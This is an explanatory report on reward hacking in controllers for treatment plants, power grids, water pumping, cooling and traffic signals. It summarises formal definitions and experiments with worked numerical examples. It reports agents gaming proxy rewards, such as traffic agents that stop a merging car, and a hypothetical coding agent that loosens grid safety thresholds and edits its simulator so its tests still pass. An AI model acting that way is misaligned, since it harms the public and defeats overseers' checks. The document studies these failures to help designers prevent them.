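An hour spent tuning the blowers saves a plant 50 euros of electricity. An hour spent checking the sludge under a microscope prevents 80 euros of damage on average, but nobody can measure damage that did not happen. The plant offers its staff a tenth of any electricity savings, so they earn 5 euros for each hour of tuning and nothing for checking. Each hour they move from checking to tuning reduces measured electricity use but costs the plant a net 30 euros on average, not counting the bonus.

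The designer of a reward function is in much the same position as the employer, except that, as *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* points out, the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent in AI. The designer can read every term and weight, and can therefore work out some of the distortions before training. The earlier calculation of when spilling solids over the weir improves the score is an example.

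### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They represent the true objective by a number, the true reward, and compare it with the proxy. Let *J* be the total reward that a policy can expect to collect. The two rewards are hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

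$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Switching from π to π′ improves the score and worsens the outcome. Holding oxygen at 2.5 and holding it at 0.8 are such a pair of policies. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, meaning that no improvement in the proxy can reduce the true reward.

Leaving something out of a proxy does not always make it hackable. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans some of a house's three equally important rooms. If the score counts two of the rooms, the robot can never score higher by cleaning fewer rooms. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. The omission is harmless only if everything omitted, combined, matters no more than any single thing the score counts.

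#### What the theorem says

The main theorem applies to controllers whose available policies include every small change in action probabilities around some starting policy. For these controllers, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all the available policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof relies on the fact that a policy's total reward is the sum of the rewards for each combination of state and action, weighted by how often the policy produces that combination, with later visits counting for less. If two reward functions assign different values to these combinations, some small shift in behaviour will raise one total and lower the other, except in the two cases given in the theorem.

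Example:

A controller can choose set points of 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, and its score is the share of time that oxygen is above 2, where lower is better. If the controller has to hold one set point all day, ranking the set points by score never reverses their ranking by footprint, although 2.5 and 3.5 get the same score.

The score is safe when the controller must hold one of three settings all day, but it becomes hackable when the controller can switch between them. Holding 2.5 throughout gives a score of 100% and an average footprint of 250. Spending 40% of the time at 1.5 and 60% at 3.5 improves the score to 60% but worsens the average footprint to 270.

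The theorem makes no assumption about how the system responds to actions, but it does assume that:

- the numbers of states and actions are finite;
- the reward depends on the current state and action, without reference to earlier ones.

A treatment plant's measurements are continuous, so the theorem strictly applies only to a simplified version of the plant with a finite number of readings and settings. The theorem covers a penalty for switching blowers on and off only if the state records whether each blower was already running.

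The result still holds if one considers only policies that come close to the best possible proxy score, or only policies that act almost without randomness. It does not hold for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any such list whose policies do not all behave identically, at least one useful unhackable proxy exists that is not equivalent to the true reward, but the designer's chosen proxy may still be hackable.

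#### Why the definition is demanding

A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however unlikely training is to produce either policy and however small the loss. The definition also counts cases where an excellent policy scores poorly, though an algorithm that optimizes for high scores would rarely find such a policy.

Example:

The designer of the oxygen controller adds a penalty for nitrous oxide but underestimates it, using 200 instead of 600. The proxy cost at 0.8 is now 80 + 140 = 220, still lower than the 250 at 2.5, so the proxy remains hackable. But the proxy cost is now lowest at 1.5, where the true footprint is also lowest. Any penalty above 100 has this effect, so here the designer could underestimate the harm by a factor of almost six and still get the best set point.

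Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. But their theorem does mean that a narrow task is not enough to make a narrow score, such as energy use, safe to optimise without limit. They conclude that designers who optimise a reward need to restrict either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. In the invented plant, for example, a minimum set point of 1.5 would make energy and footprint identical.

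Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) show that optimising a proxy that covers only some of the features that matter can push the true reward arbitrarily low. Their result assumes that each further unit of a good thing is worth less and takes more resources to obtain. In the invented plant, the damage is limited because it stops growing when the set point reaches zero.

### Correlation under a reference policy

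A more practical definition starts from how people choose proxies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that a designer usually has some normal pattern of behaviour in mind and picks a score that works well for it. This pattern, called the base policy, serves as the reference policy, the trusted way of running the system.

A reward counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward while the reference policy is in charge:

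$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \tilde J_{\text{ref}}}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R - J_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma}\right] > 0$$

*R̃* and *R* are the proxy reward and the true reward for a state and action. The two *J* terms are their averages under the reference policy, and the two σ terms are their standard deviations. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated over the states and actions that the reference policy produces.

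Reward hacking then means that a policy trained on the proxy obtains less true reward than the reference policy:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$$

Example:

The invented plant's operators divide their time equally between set points of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The proxy reward is minus the energy, and the true reward is minus the footprint. The two are equal over this range, so their correlation, *r*, is exactly 1. Despite this, a controller trained on energy alone engages in reward hacking. It moves to 0.8, the lowest set point it can reach, which raises the footprint from the operators' average of 250 to 500.

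With a lower limit of 1.4, the controller would have a footprint of 200. This is worse than the 150 at a set point of 1.5 but better than the operators' average, so it does not count as reward hacking under the correlation definition.

The correlation depends heavily on where the reference policy spends time. The table shows how it changes if the operators also spend some of their time at 0.8 and divide the rest equally as before.

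| Share of time at 0.8 | Correlation between proxy and true reward |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | −0.12 |

At 20%, energy no longer qualifies as a proxy. A short trial at low oxygen would therefore reveal the problem if the plant measured nitrous oxide during it. Without a gas sensor, nobody could calculate *r* for any of these rows.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much true reward a new policy can lose compared with the reference policy. The limit applies only to policies whose states and actions all occur under the reference policy, so it does not cover the move to 0.8. A later section describes the training method they base on this result.

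### The Pan experiments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, carried out an early systematic experiment on how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable. They used four simulated tasks: driving automated cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For these tasks they wrote nine faulty proxies of three kinds:

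- misweighting: the proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance;
- ontological: the proxy uses a different quantity to express the same idea, such as average speed for short journeys;
- scope: the proxy measures only part of the area or period that matters.

They trained agents on each proxy and then calculated the true reward, which the agents never received.

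| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward as the networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No fall |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commuting time | Ontological | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Abrupt fall |
| COVID | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Misweighting | No fall |
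| COVID | No political cost | Ontological | Abrupt fall |
| Atari | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No fall |
| Atari | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No fall |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Fall without an abrupt change |

The treatment-plant indices contain all three kinds of fault. They price pollution too low, which is a misweighting, and they score only seven days of operation, which is a scope error. They also leave out nitrous oxide, which resembles leaving out political cost, an omission Pan and colleagues classify as an ontological error.

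#### How the agents became more capable

The main test enlarged the neural networks, increasing the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude depending on the task. Three smaller tests changed something else:

- With longer training on the Atari game, proxy and true reward first rose together, and then the true reward fell.
- With finer control of acceleration in traffic, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.
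- With more testing for COVID, which gave the agent better information, the proxy reward was similar and the true reward slightly lower.

A reward can pass one test of capability and still fail another. The Atari proxy also gave smooth movement too little weight, but this fault caused no fall when only the network size changed.

#### The car that would not merge

In the traffic task with the clearest change, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true reward favours short commuting times, and the proxy is average speed. Agents with small networks let the automated car merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. Agents with larger networks stopped it on the ramp, so the highway traffic flowed freely and average speed rose, but the people stuck on the ramp never arrived.

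Example:

Twenty cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car merges, all 21 drive at 20 metres a second. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 22, and the average is 440/21, or about 21. The proxy improves by 5%, while one journey becomes endless. (These speeds are invented.)

The behaviour changed suddenly. A designer who tested a few small networks would have seen good results on both rewards, and extending that trend to larger networks would not have predicted the stopped car.

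#### How much the true rewards prove

In the other two tasks where the true reward fell, whether the outcome was worse depends on whose interests that reward represents. The larger COVID agents tightened restrictions early, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also included the political cost of acting before the public could see an outbreak. Some public health officials would call early tightening good policy.

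In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. Larger agents reduced the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units. The larger agents' treatment still cost more overall, though many patients would prefer it.

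These choices do not affect the traffic results, where few people would defend the stopped car. They do mean that "five of the nine proxies failed" describes only the nine pairs of rewards the researchers selected, and cannot be used to estimate how often proxies fail in practice.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the failures came from proxies that were only weakly correlated with the true reward. In most of the cases they examined, the correlation was positive early in training and remained positive, but lower, afterwards. They then proposed a way to detect harmful policies automatically, which is a method for monitoring a running system.

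### What a later test confirmed

Laidlaw and colleagues returned to three of the four tasks and built a reference policy for each by imitating human-like driving, a standard insulin controller and a mixture of pandemic strategies. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with values closer to zero being better.

| Task | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
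|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In all three tasks, policies trained on the proxy alone did much worse than the reference policy, even though proxy and true reward were positively correlated under the reference policy. The same happened in a small grid world and with a language model.

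This confirms that the failures are reproducible, but the researchers adjusted the training settings to ensure reward hacking would occur so that they could test ways of preventing it. The results therefore do not show how often it occurs with ordinary settings. The researchers also used one network size for each task, so they did not retest the abrupt falls.

The insulin case reversed the roles. Health was the true reward, and the proxy put the cost of insulin first. This is closer to the usual worry about infrastructure, because cost is easier to measure than harm.

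The traffic task also shows how much a correlation depends on the behaviour it is measured on. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between average speed and the true reward across runs of their own agents, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one under human-like driving. An engineer who checks a proxy against historical records is making the same kind of measurement as Laidlaw and colleagues.

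### Failures that nobody can list in advance

A designer who discovers a failure can usually correct the reward. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a complex system can fail in too many ways for anyone to list and exclude them all beforehand.

Consequentialist objectives score outcomes without regard to the actions that produced them. In one hypothetical example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a severe blackout grows. Even if the utility discovered both changes and forbade them, the agent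 could still reach the same score in other ways.

Marklund and colleagues prove that the reward must convey a minimum number of bits about what the designer wants, or a highly capable agent will do worse than a chosen safety threshold. The minimum is a quantity that grows with the difficulty of picking out a safe outcome, divided by the attainability, which is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome. If specific outcomes are hard to attain, the reward has to describe many safe alternatives.

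Example:

If the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where optimising an arbitrary reward scores about 0.01, the first factor is 2.3 bits. The minimum information the reward has to convey is then 2.3 million bits if the attainability is one in a million, and under 5 bits if it is one half.

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so one outcome being bad is no evidence about similar ones. An extended version allows groups of outcomes with the same value but still treats the groups as independent. The theorem also assumes an agent that knows its environment and optimises perfectly.

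### How far this applies to a plant with few actuators

A controller that sets only the oxygen level of a treatment plant fits these assumptions poorly. It cannot edit the simulator or the alarm thresholds. Neighbouring set points usually have similar outcomes, so a few trials are informative about the rest. A competent controller can also fairly reliably reach broad goals, such as clean effluent with sludge that settles. If outcomes are grouped that broadly, attainability is high and the minimum information the theorem requires is very low. This removes one reason to think the reward is impossible to write, though writing it may still be hard.

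With only one control to set, engineers can test every option. For example, set points from 0 to 3.5 in steps of 0.1 give 36 cases. Seven controls with ten levels each give 10 million. If each simulation took a minute, testing them all would take 19 years on one processor or about a week on a thousand.

These counts cover only constant settings. A controller that chooses among five set points every 15 minutes has 5⁹⁶ possible sequences a day, a number with 68 digits. Most have much the same effect because a large tank smooths out brief changes, but some do not. The A2C agent that swung between very low and very high oxygen controlled only one setting, yet checking constant set points would have missed the wear it could cause.

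A controller with few actuators can still cause many kinds of harm. Low oxygen alone can produce nitrous oxide and encourage the bacteria that stop sludge from settling. The standard benchmark simulates neither effect, so running all 36 cases through it would not reveal them. For a small controller, the effects missing from the model are therefore a bigger obstacle to identifying harms than the number of actions the controller can take.

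The argument that designers cannot list every failure gets stronger as a controller can adjust more things, and is strongest if software can change its own limits or tests. Marklund and colleagues also prove that some proxy with limited information can still improve on the starting point if the agent's capabilities are restricted by the right amount. The invented plant behaves this way. Starting from 2.5, a controller that may lower the set point by at most 1 stops at 1.5 and cuts the footprint to 150. If it may lower the set point by 2, it goes to 0.5 and the footprint is 650. The theorem does not give the right limit for a real plant, and an engineer could not find it from the energy readings alone.

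## Incomplete objectives in power grids, water networks, cooling and traffic signals

Controllers for power grids, pumps, cooling systems and traffic signals also optimise scores that leave out important effects. The evidence of harm is weaker than for sludge wasting, and it falls into three grades:

- shown: a controller improved its score while measurements showed that the true outcome got worse;
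- measured as a side effect: something else got worse as the controller pursued its score, but the study does not establish an overall loss;
- argued: the harm follows from the formula or from physics, without an experiment.

The agent that stopped removing sludge in the experiments by Croll and colleagues belongs to the first grade, though only in simulation. None of the cases below belongs to that grade.

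### Power grids

A power line heats up as it carries more current, so each line has a thermal limit. If a line fails, its power shifts to other lines and can overload them. Operators can relieve a line by paying power stations to change their output (redispatch). They can also change the connections inside a substation, which reroutes the power at almost no direct cost.

Much of the research on learned grid control uses Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE, and the competitions built on it. The agent acts every five minutes of simulated time, and a run typically lasts a simulated week or month. The run ends early if the grid collapses or any demand goes unmet.

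*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of these agents, gives a common reward based on how much capacity each line has left:

$$R = \sum_{e}\left(1-(1-M_e)^2\right), \qquad M_e = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{F_e}{L_e}\right)$$

*F* is the current on line *e* and *L* is its limit. Other agents in the survey receive rewards for low maximum line loading, low energy losses or each step they survive.

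The formula itself has two gaps. A line at 101% of its limit and a line at 200% both add zero to the score, and a disconnected line adds the full amount because it carries no current. Some designers added penalties for overloads or disconnected lines to correct for this.

Small changes to the reward formula can also reverse what it encourages. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard competition reward as a sum of squared margins.

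Example:

Two identical lines together carry as much current as one of them could carry alone.

| Arrangement | Survey's formula | Sum of squared margins |
|---|---|---|
| Each line at 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| One line at 100%, the other at 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The survey's formula rewards sharing the load across lines, while the squared margins reward loading one line to its limit. The squared version may be a misprint, but an agent trained on it as printed would be rewarded for choosing the riskier arrangement.

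A broader objective comes from Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark designed with grid operators:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{survive}} + \beta R_{\text{overload}} + \eta R_{\text{cost}}$$

The three terms reward keeping the grid running, penalise overloaded and disconnected lines, and charge for redispatch and energy losses.

#### Switching wear: measured as a side effect

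Marchesini and colleagues describe switching as "virtually free" but note a debate about how often operators can switch equipment without degrading it. Grid2Op makes agents wait before they act on the same line again, which limits how often they can switch it but does not penalize wear.

Few of the rewards in the survey discourage switching. One subtracts points as the grid moves away from its normal layout. Another, used by the winner of the 2023 competition, adds 4 points whenever the agent does nothing. To match this bonus in a single step, an action would have to cut the highest line loading from 200% to zero, although an improvement that lasts for many steps can still outweigh it.

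In the RL2Grid experiments, agents that scored better tended to switch grid connections more often, but nobody measured how the extra switching affected equipment.

Recent studies still leave wear out of their main results. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) defines risk as the highest line loading and reports reward, steps survived and decision time. On a grid with 36 substations, its agent earned 94.6% of the reward of an exhaustive one-step search and decided about 200 times faster. The agent acts only when a line is heavily loaded, which should limit switching, but the paper's reported metrics don't include the number of switches.

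Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, let the agent act even when the grid is not at risk. They report consistent reductions in energy losses across 20 scenarios, but acting more freely also gives the agent more chances to switch equipment for a small saving.

Lautenbacher and colleagues tested the effect of including switching in the reward. They trained some agents on line loading alone and others on line loading, switching frequency and distance from the normal layout. The table shows how much of a simulated week the grid stayed in operation.

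| Random line outages | Line loading only | All three objectives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 95% |
| Up to two a day | 59% | 98% |
| Up to four a day | 66% | 90% |

The agents trained on line loading alone kept the grid running for less time, especially when lines failed. This suggests that frequent switching and unusual layouts can make a grid more vulnerable, as well as causing wear.

The comparison gives the broader objective an advantage, however, because the researchers trained several policies with different weights and reported the one that lasted longest, while the line-loading objective had no weights to vary. The tests also used a grid with only five substations and covered two scenarios. Oddly, the line-loading agents did better with four outages a day than with two, which suggests that chance had a large influence.

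#### Uneven loss of supply: argued

If a grid cannot meet all demand, someone has to decide which customers lose power. RL2Grid's optional safety constraint is 1 if generation is below demand and 0 otherwise, so it treats a shortage of 1 megawatt the same as one of 1,000 megawatts and does not record which district lost power. A run also ends at the first unmet demand, so the results cannot show how an agent would share out longer cuts.

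Some rewards would even favour cutting supply if this rule did not exist. One agent in the survey receives 70% of its ordinary reward from a term that rises as generators produce less:

$$R_e = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,(P_i^{\max}-P_i)}{\sum_i c_i P_i^{\max}}$$

*P* is a generator's output and *c* is its cost. In Grid2Op, an agent does not gain by leaving demand unmet, because doing so ends the run and deducts 20 points. If a designer used the same reward on a system that can disconnect some customers and keep running, each disconnection could raise the score.

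Ending a run early can also become attractive if the reward for continuing is negative.

Example:

Another reward in the survey is the ratio of consumption to generation minus 0.9, with a penalty of 1 for a collapse. If losses reach 12%, the agent loses 0.02 points at every step, which adds up to the collapse penalty after 50 steps, or just over four hours. If losses will stay this high for longer than that and later rewards are not discounted, the agent scores better by collapsing the grid at once.

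Transmission losses are usually much lower, so this problem is unlikely, although the formula allows it. RL2Grid's survival term guards against it if the term's weight is large enough.

#### Faults outside the scenarios: measured as a side effect

Grid operators plan for the loss of any single component, a rule known as N-1 security. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues write that Grid2Op ends a run if the agent violates this rule. Marchesini and colleagues, whose team includes Grid2Op's designer, describe a weaker test in their benchmark, where an "opponent" disconnects lines at random. They list exhaustive N-1 testing as future work.

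Example:

RL2Grid's largest grids have 186 lines. If four lines chosen uniformly at random fail every day for a week, any given line has an 86% chance of not failing that week. Over many weeks of training, every line would eventually fail, but not every line would fail at the hour when its loss would do the most damage.

Random outages can still reveal weaknesses, as they did for the agents trained on line loading alone. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) reports that an agent without a runtime shield (a check that blocks unsafe actions) lasted 164 of 200 steps normally but only 50 after a forced outage. This single-author preprint still contains drafting notes, so the figures need confirmation.

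Many agents are not yet capable enough for these tests to provide much evidence about whether they exploit gaps in their objectives. In RL2Grid, the PPO algorithm kept a grid with 14 substations running for 74% of the month, but a grid with 118 substations and random outages for only 4%. An agent that fails within days has had little chance to find ways of increasing its reward that cause slow damage.

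Some designers accept higher costs to avoid such failures. The reward in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) puts grid survival ahead of line use and economic efficiency. It also favours taking no action.

### Drinking-water pumping

A water utility pumps treated water into raised tanks, from which it flows to customers. The usual objective is to minimise the electricity bill

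$$\text{cost} = \sum_t p_t\,E_t$$

where *p* is the price and *E* the energy used in each period, while keeping enough water in the tanks. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) follows this approach. Its method uses tank levels, electricity tariffs and demand forecasts to choose pump settings that save money within operating constraints.

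#### Water age and disinfectant: argued

Chlorine in drinking water breaks down over time, so water that stays too long in a tank may lose its protection against microbes. The average storage time is the average volume in the tank divided by the daily demand it serves. If electricity is cheap at night, a controller can save money by pumping most of the next day's water into the tank then, which raises the average volume and therefore the storage time. It may also keep a larger reserve to avoid pumping when electricity is expensive.

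Example:

A tank holds up to 16,000 cubic metres and is 10 metres deep. Customers use 8,000 cubic metres a day at a constant rate, and half of the chlorine breaks down every 33 hours. The last column assumes all the water has the average age.

| Pumping | Volume in the tank (m³) | Average storage time | Chlorine left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over the day | 4,800 to 6,800 | 17 hours | 70% |
| Eight hours at night | 4,800 to 10,133 | 22 hours | 63% |
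| Eight hours at night, larger reserve | 9,000 to 14,333 | 35 hours | 48% |

A score based on electricity cost improves with night pumping, regardless of the effect on chlorine in the water. Night pumping need not be harmful if the tank level is allowed to fall during the day, so that some of the old water is replaced. The operators studied in *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski, 2022) fill the tanks before the morning peak and let them drain during the day to preserve water quality.

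The tank in the example has the same dimensions as theirs, but their utility pays the same price at all times of day. Their reward combines pump efficiency, safe tank levels, few pump switches and water quality. It represents water quality with a single yes-or-no value for whether the tank level has fallen below 6 metres that day. As printed, the formula gives the agent a 10-point bonus the first time this happens.

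All three pumping patterns in the example would earn the same bonus, although average storage time ranges from 17 to 35 hours. An agent could even hold the level just below 6 metres all day, so that the pumps supply customers directly and the water in the tank is hardly replaced.

A small slip in the efficiency term can reverse the objective. The main equation uses exp(−kW/*Q*), where kW is the pump's power and *Q* its flow, but the pseudocode uses exp(−*Q*/kW). For pumps that deliver 5 and 4 cubic metres per kilowatt-hour, the equation gives 0.82 and 0.78, so the more efficient pump scores higher. The pseudocode gives 0.007 and 0.018, which favours the less efficient one.

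Researchers can also make chlorine the main objective. Monsia (2026), in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, evolved neural networks that decide where and when to add chlorine. They had four goals:

- use little chlorine in total;
- keep concentrations even across the network;
- keep the maximum within safe bounds;
- spread the doses regularly over time.

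The evolved controllers outperformed PPO on a learned emulator of the water network and offered a range of trade-offs between the goals. The four goals, as listed, do not include a minimum concentration. Adding no chlorine would use the least, keep concentrations perfectly even and never exceed the maximum. Unless the formulas behind the goals set a lower limit, the optimization needs one as a separate constraint.

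The reward in the water-network task of *Gym4ReaL* (2025) has two terms, which appear from their labels to measure demand satisfaction and tank overflow. It has no separate penalty for energy use, so an agent has little incentive to avoid inefficient pumping and the higher electricity bill it brings, as long as the agent supplies enough water and does not overfill the tanks.

#### Pressure surges: argued

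Stopping a pump abruptly sends a pressure wave through the pipe, which can cause leaks or bursts. For a sudden change in flow speed Δ*v*, the change in pressure is

$$\Delta p = \rho\,c\,\Delta v$$

where ρ is the density of water and *c* is the speed of the wave. If the flow slows by half a metre per second and the wave travels at 1,000 metres per second, the surge is about 5 bar, or the pressure under 50 metres of water.

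Donâncio and colleagues penalise pump switches, which should make surges less frequent. However, their data have only one reading a minute, and a surge can pass in seconds. A controller trained on such data cannot learn to distinguish gentle shutdowns from dangerous ones.

### Sewage pumping: measured as a side effect

The clearest measurements of a trade-off come from a pumping station at the Alcântara treatment plant in Lisbon. Five pumps lift sewage from a tank to the biological treatment stage. When the level in the tank is higher, the pumps lift the sewage a shorter distance and use less electricity. But above 7.2 metres, the plant diverts some sewage past part of the treatment and straight to its outlet, and at 8 metres the tank overflows.

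Filipe, Bessa and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station*, trained a PPO agent on the reward

$$r = c_1\,r_{\text{level}} - c_2\,\frac{\text{power used}}{\text{installed power}}$$

The level term is +3 if the tank is between 3 and 7.2 metres and −600 if it is not. (The printed formula has a plus sign before the power term, but the text describes it as a penalty.) The researchers tested two sets of weights over 90 days of data:

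| | Electricity (MWh) | Alarms above 7.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 379.8 | 1,671 |
| RL, priority on the level (*c*₁ = 1, *c*₂ = 0.5) | 369.7 | 4.6 |
| RL, priority on energy (*c*₁ = 0.5, *c*₂ = 1) | 316.5 | 38.7 |

Giving energy more weight saved another 53 megawatt-hours but caused about eight times as many alarms. Each alarm means that partly treated sewage may leave the plant and enter the river. The reward counts time above the limit but not the volume diverted.

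Incomplete learning is a more likely explanation for this result than reward hacking. Even with priority on energy, the agent had far fewer alarms than the existing rules. If the same level points applied in this test, its additional energy savings over the more cautious agent gained it about 2,900 points, but its 34 extra alarms lost it about 10,300. It would have scored higher under its own reward by copying the more cautious agent.

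The comparison with the existing rules is also uneven. The figures for the rules come from plant records, while the RL agents ran in an emulator fitted to those records. The researchers excluded all data from above 7.2 metres from the part of the emulator that predicts pump output, because diversion made the flow readings unreliable. The emulator is therefore least tested near the limit, where an energy-saving agent tends to operate.

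Filipe and colleagues attribute the savings to the higher tank level. But an agent without flow forecasts kept the same average level as the existing rules and used 22% more electricity, so the choice of pumps or errors in the emulator must also matter.

They warn that an agent will repeatedly exploit any range in which the emulator wrongly predicts a high flow for little power, though they don't show this happening at this station. To reduce the risk, they simplified the model until more power always produced more flow. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward from flaws in the training environment. The emulator's errors are flaws in the environment, because even a perfect reward would not prevent an agent from exploiting them.

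### Cooling buildings and data centres

Controllers for building cooling usually minimise energy use plus a penalty when temperatures leave a comfortable range. Data centres often use power usage effectiveness (PUE):

$$\mathrm{PUE} = \frac{\text{total energy used by the site}}{\text{energy used by the computing equipment}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that cooling and other support systems used no energy at all.

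#### Water, humidity and comfort: argued

Evaporative cooling uses less electricity than mechanical chillers but consumes water. Evaporating a cubic metre of water removes about 680 kilowatt-hours of heat. A chiller that moves five units of heat per unit of electricity would need about 136 kilowatt-hours of electricity to remove the same amount. A controller scored only on energy use is therefore rewarded for evaporating as much water as it can. Adding the normal price of water to the score may not change this, because the electricity saved often costs more than the water, even during a drought.

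Removing moisture from the air also takes energy. A controller whose cost function omits humidity can save electricity by letting the air become damp, which may cause mould in buildings or corrode electronics. Similarly, a controller that optimises a building's average temperature can leave some rooms far too hot.

PUE can improve even when total energy use rises.

Example:

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total power use divided by the power its computers use. If the computers use 1,000 kilowatts and the cooling system uses 200, PUE is 1.20. If a controller then raises the air temperature, cooling might fall to 180 kilowatts while the fans inside the computers speed up and use another 40, which counts as the computers' power use. PUE falls to 1,220/1,040, or 1.17, but the site uses 20 kilowatts more.

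#### A documented deployment

Google has used learned control in its data centres. DeepMind and Google describe the system in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system selects the best action that meets its safety constraints. It has several safeguards:

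- it discards actions if it has low confidence in their effects;
- the local control system checks each instruction before carrying it out;
- operators can take back control at any time;
- the permitted operating range is narrower than the equipment allows.

Energy savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) later reported savings of about 9% and 13% in live trials at two commercial sites. Learned cooling control can therefore work on real equipment. But these figures do not measure water use, so they are not enough to determine whether omitting it from the objective caused harm.

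### Traffic signals: argued

A signal controller decides which streams of traffic get a green light and for how long. A common reward is the negative of the total queue:

$$r_t = -\sum_i q_{i,t}$$

where *q* is the number of vehicles waiting in lane *i*. Other rewards use vehicle delay. *IntelliLight* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) combines queues, delay, waiting time, signal changes and the number and travel time of vehicles that get through. Although the list is long, it contains no pedestrians.

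Example:

A traffic signal controller scored only on total vehicle delay might give the main road more green time. If each of 1,000 drivers there saves 3 seconds and each of 20 drivers on a side road waits 100 seconds longer, total vehicle delay falls by 1,000 seconds and the score improves. If 40 pedestrians also wait an extra minute each to cross, that adds 2,400 seconds that the score doesn't count. With one person in each car, total waiting time rises by 1,400 seconds.

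Long waits can also lead pedestrians to cross on red, and measuring vehicle delay does not capture this. A push button alone cannot count pedestrians, since one press may represent one person or twenty.

Queue length is also an imperfect guide to emissions. One car waiting 60 seconds and six cars waiting 10 seconds each add the same amount to queue length summed over time, but the six cars usually burn more fuel because each has to stop and accelerate again. Adding an emissions term could therefore lead a controller to keep the main road moving by making cars on side roads wait longer, a harm the objective would still omit.

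In the highway experiment by Pan and colleagues, a traffic agent improved average speed in a way that disadvantaged drivers on a ramp, but the agent controlled automated cars, not traffic signals.

### What makes exploitation more likely

The table compares the harms by when they appear and who bears them.

| Omitted harm | Evidence | When it appears | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of treatment after sludge wasting stops | Shown in simulation | Days to weeks | River users and wildlife |
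| Diversion of partly treated sewage | Side effect | Minutes | River users and wildlife |
| Weaker response to grid outages | Side effect | At the next outage | Electricity customers |
| Wear from grid switching | Side effect (switching only) | Years | Grid operator |
| Loss of disinfectant | Argued | Hours to days | Water customers |
| High water use for cooling | Argued | At once, but worst in a drought | Other water users |
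| Long waits at signals | Argued | Minutes | Pedestrians and side-road drivers |

*Wide actuator authority* has the most direct support, because in the Croll experiments the agent that controlled sludge wasting broke the effluent limits. Grid agents could have far more freedom, since a single substation can have over 65,000 configurations, but researchers usually give them a much shorter list of actions. For RL2Grid, Marchesini and colleagues ranked actions by how long each kept the grid running. Such a list excludes many actions that cause a quick collapse, but not those that slowly wear out equipment.

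Harm is harder for an agent to learn from when it develops slowly. An overloaded power line affects the reward within minutes, so the agent can connect the overload with its action. Equipment wear may appear only after years, well beyond a training run of a week or a month. Traffic delays appear quickly, so they are easier to include in the reward once someone decides to count them.

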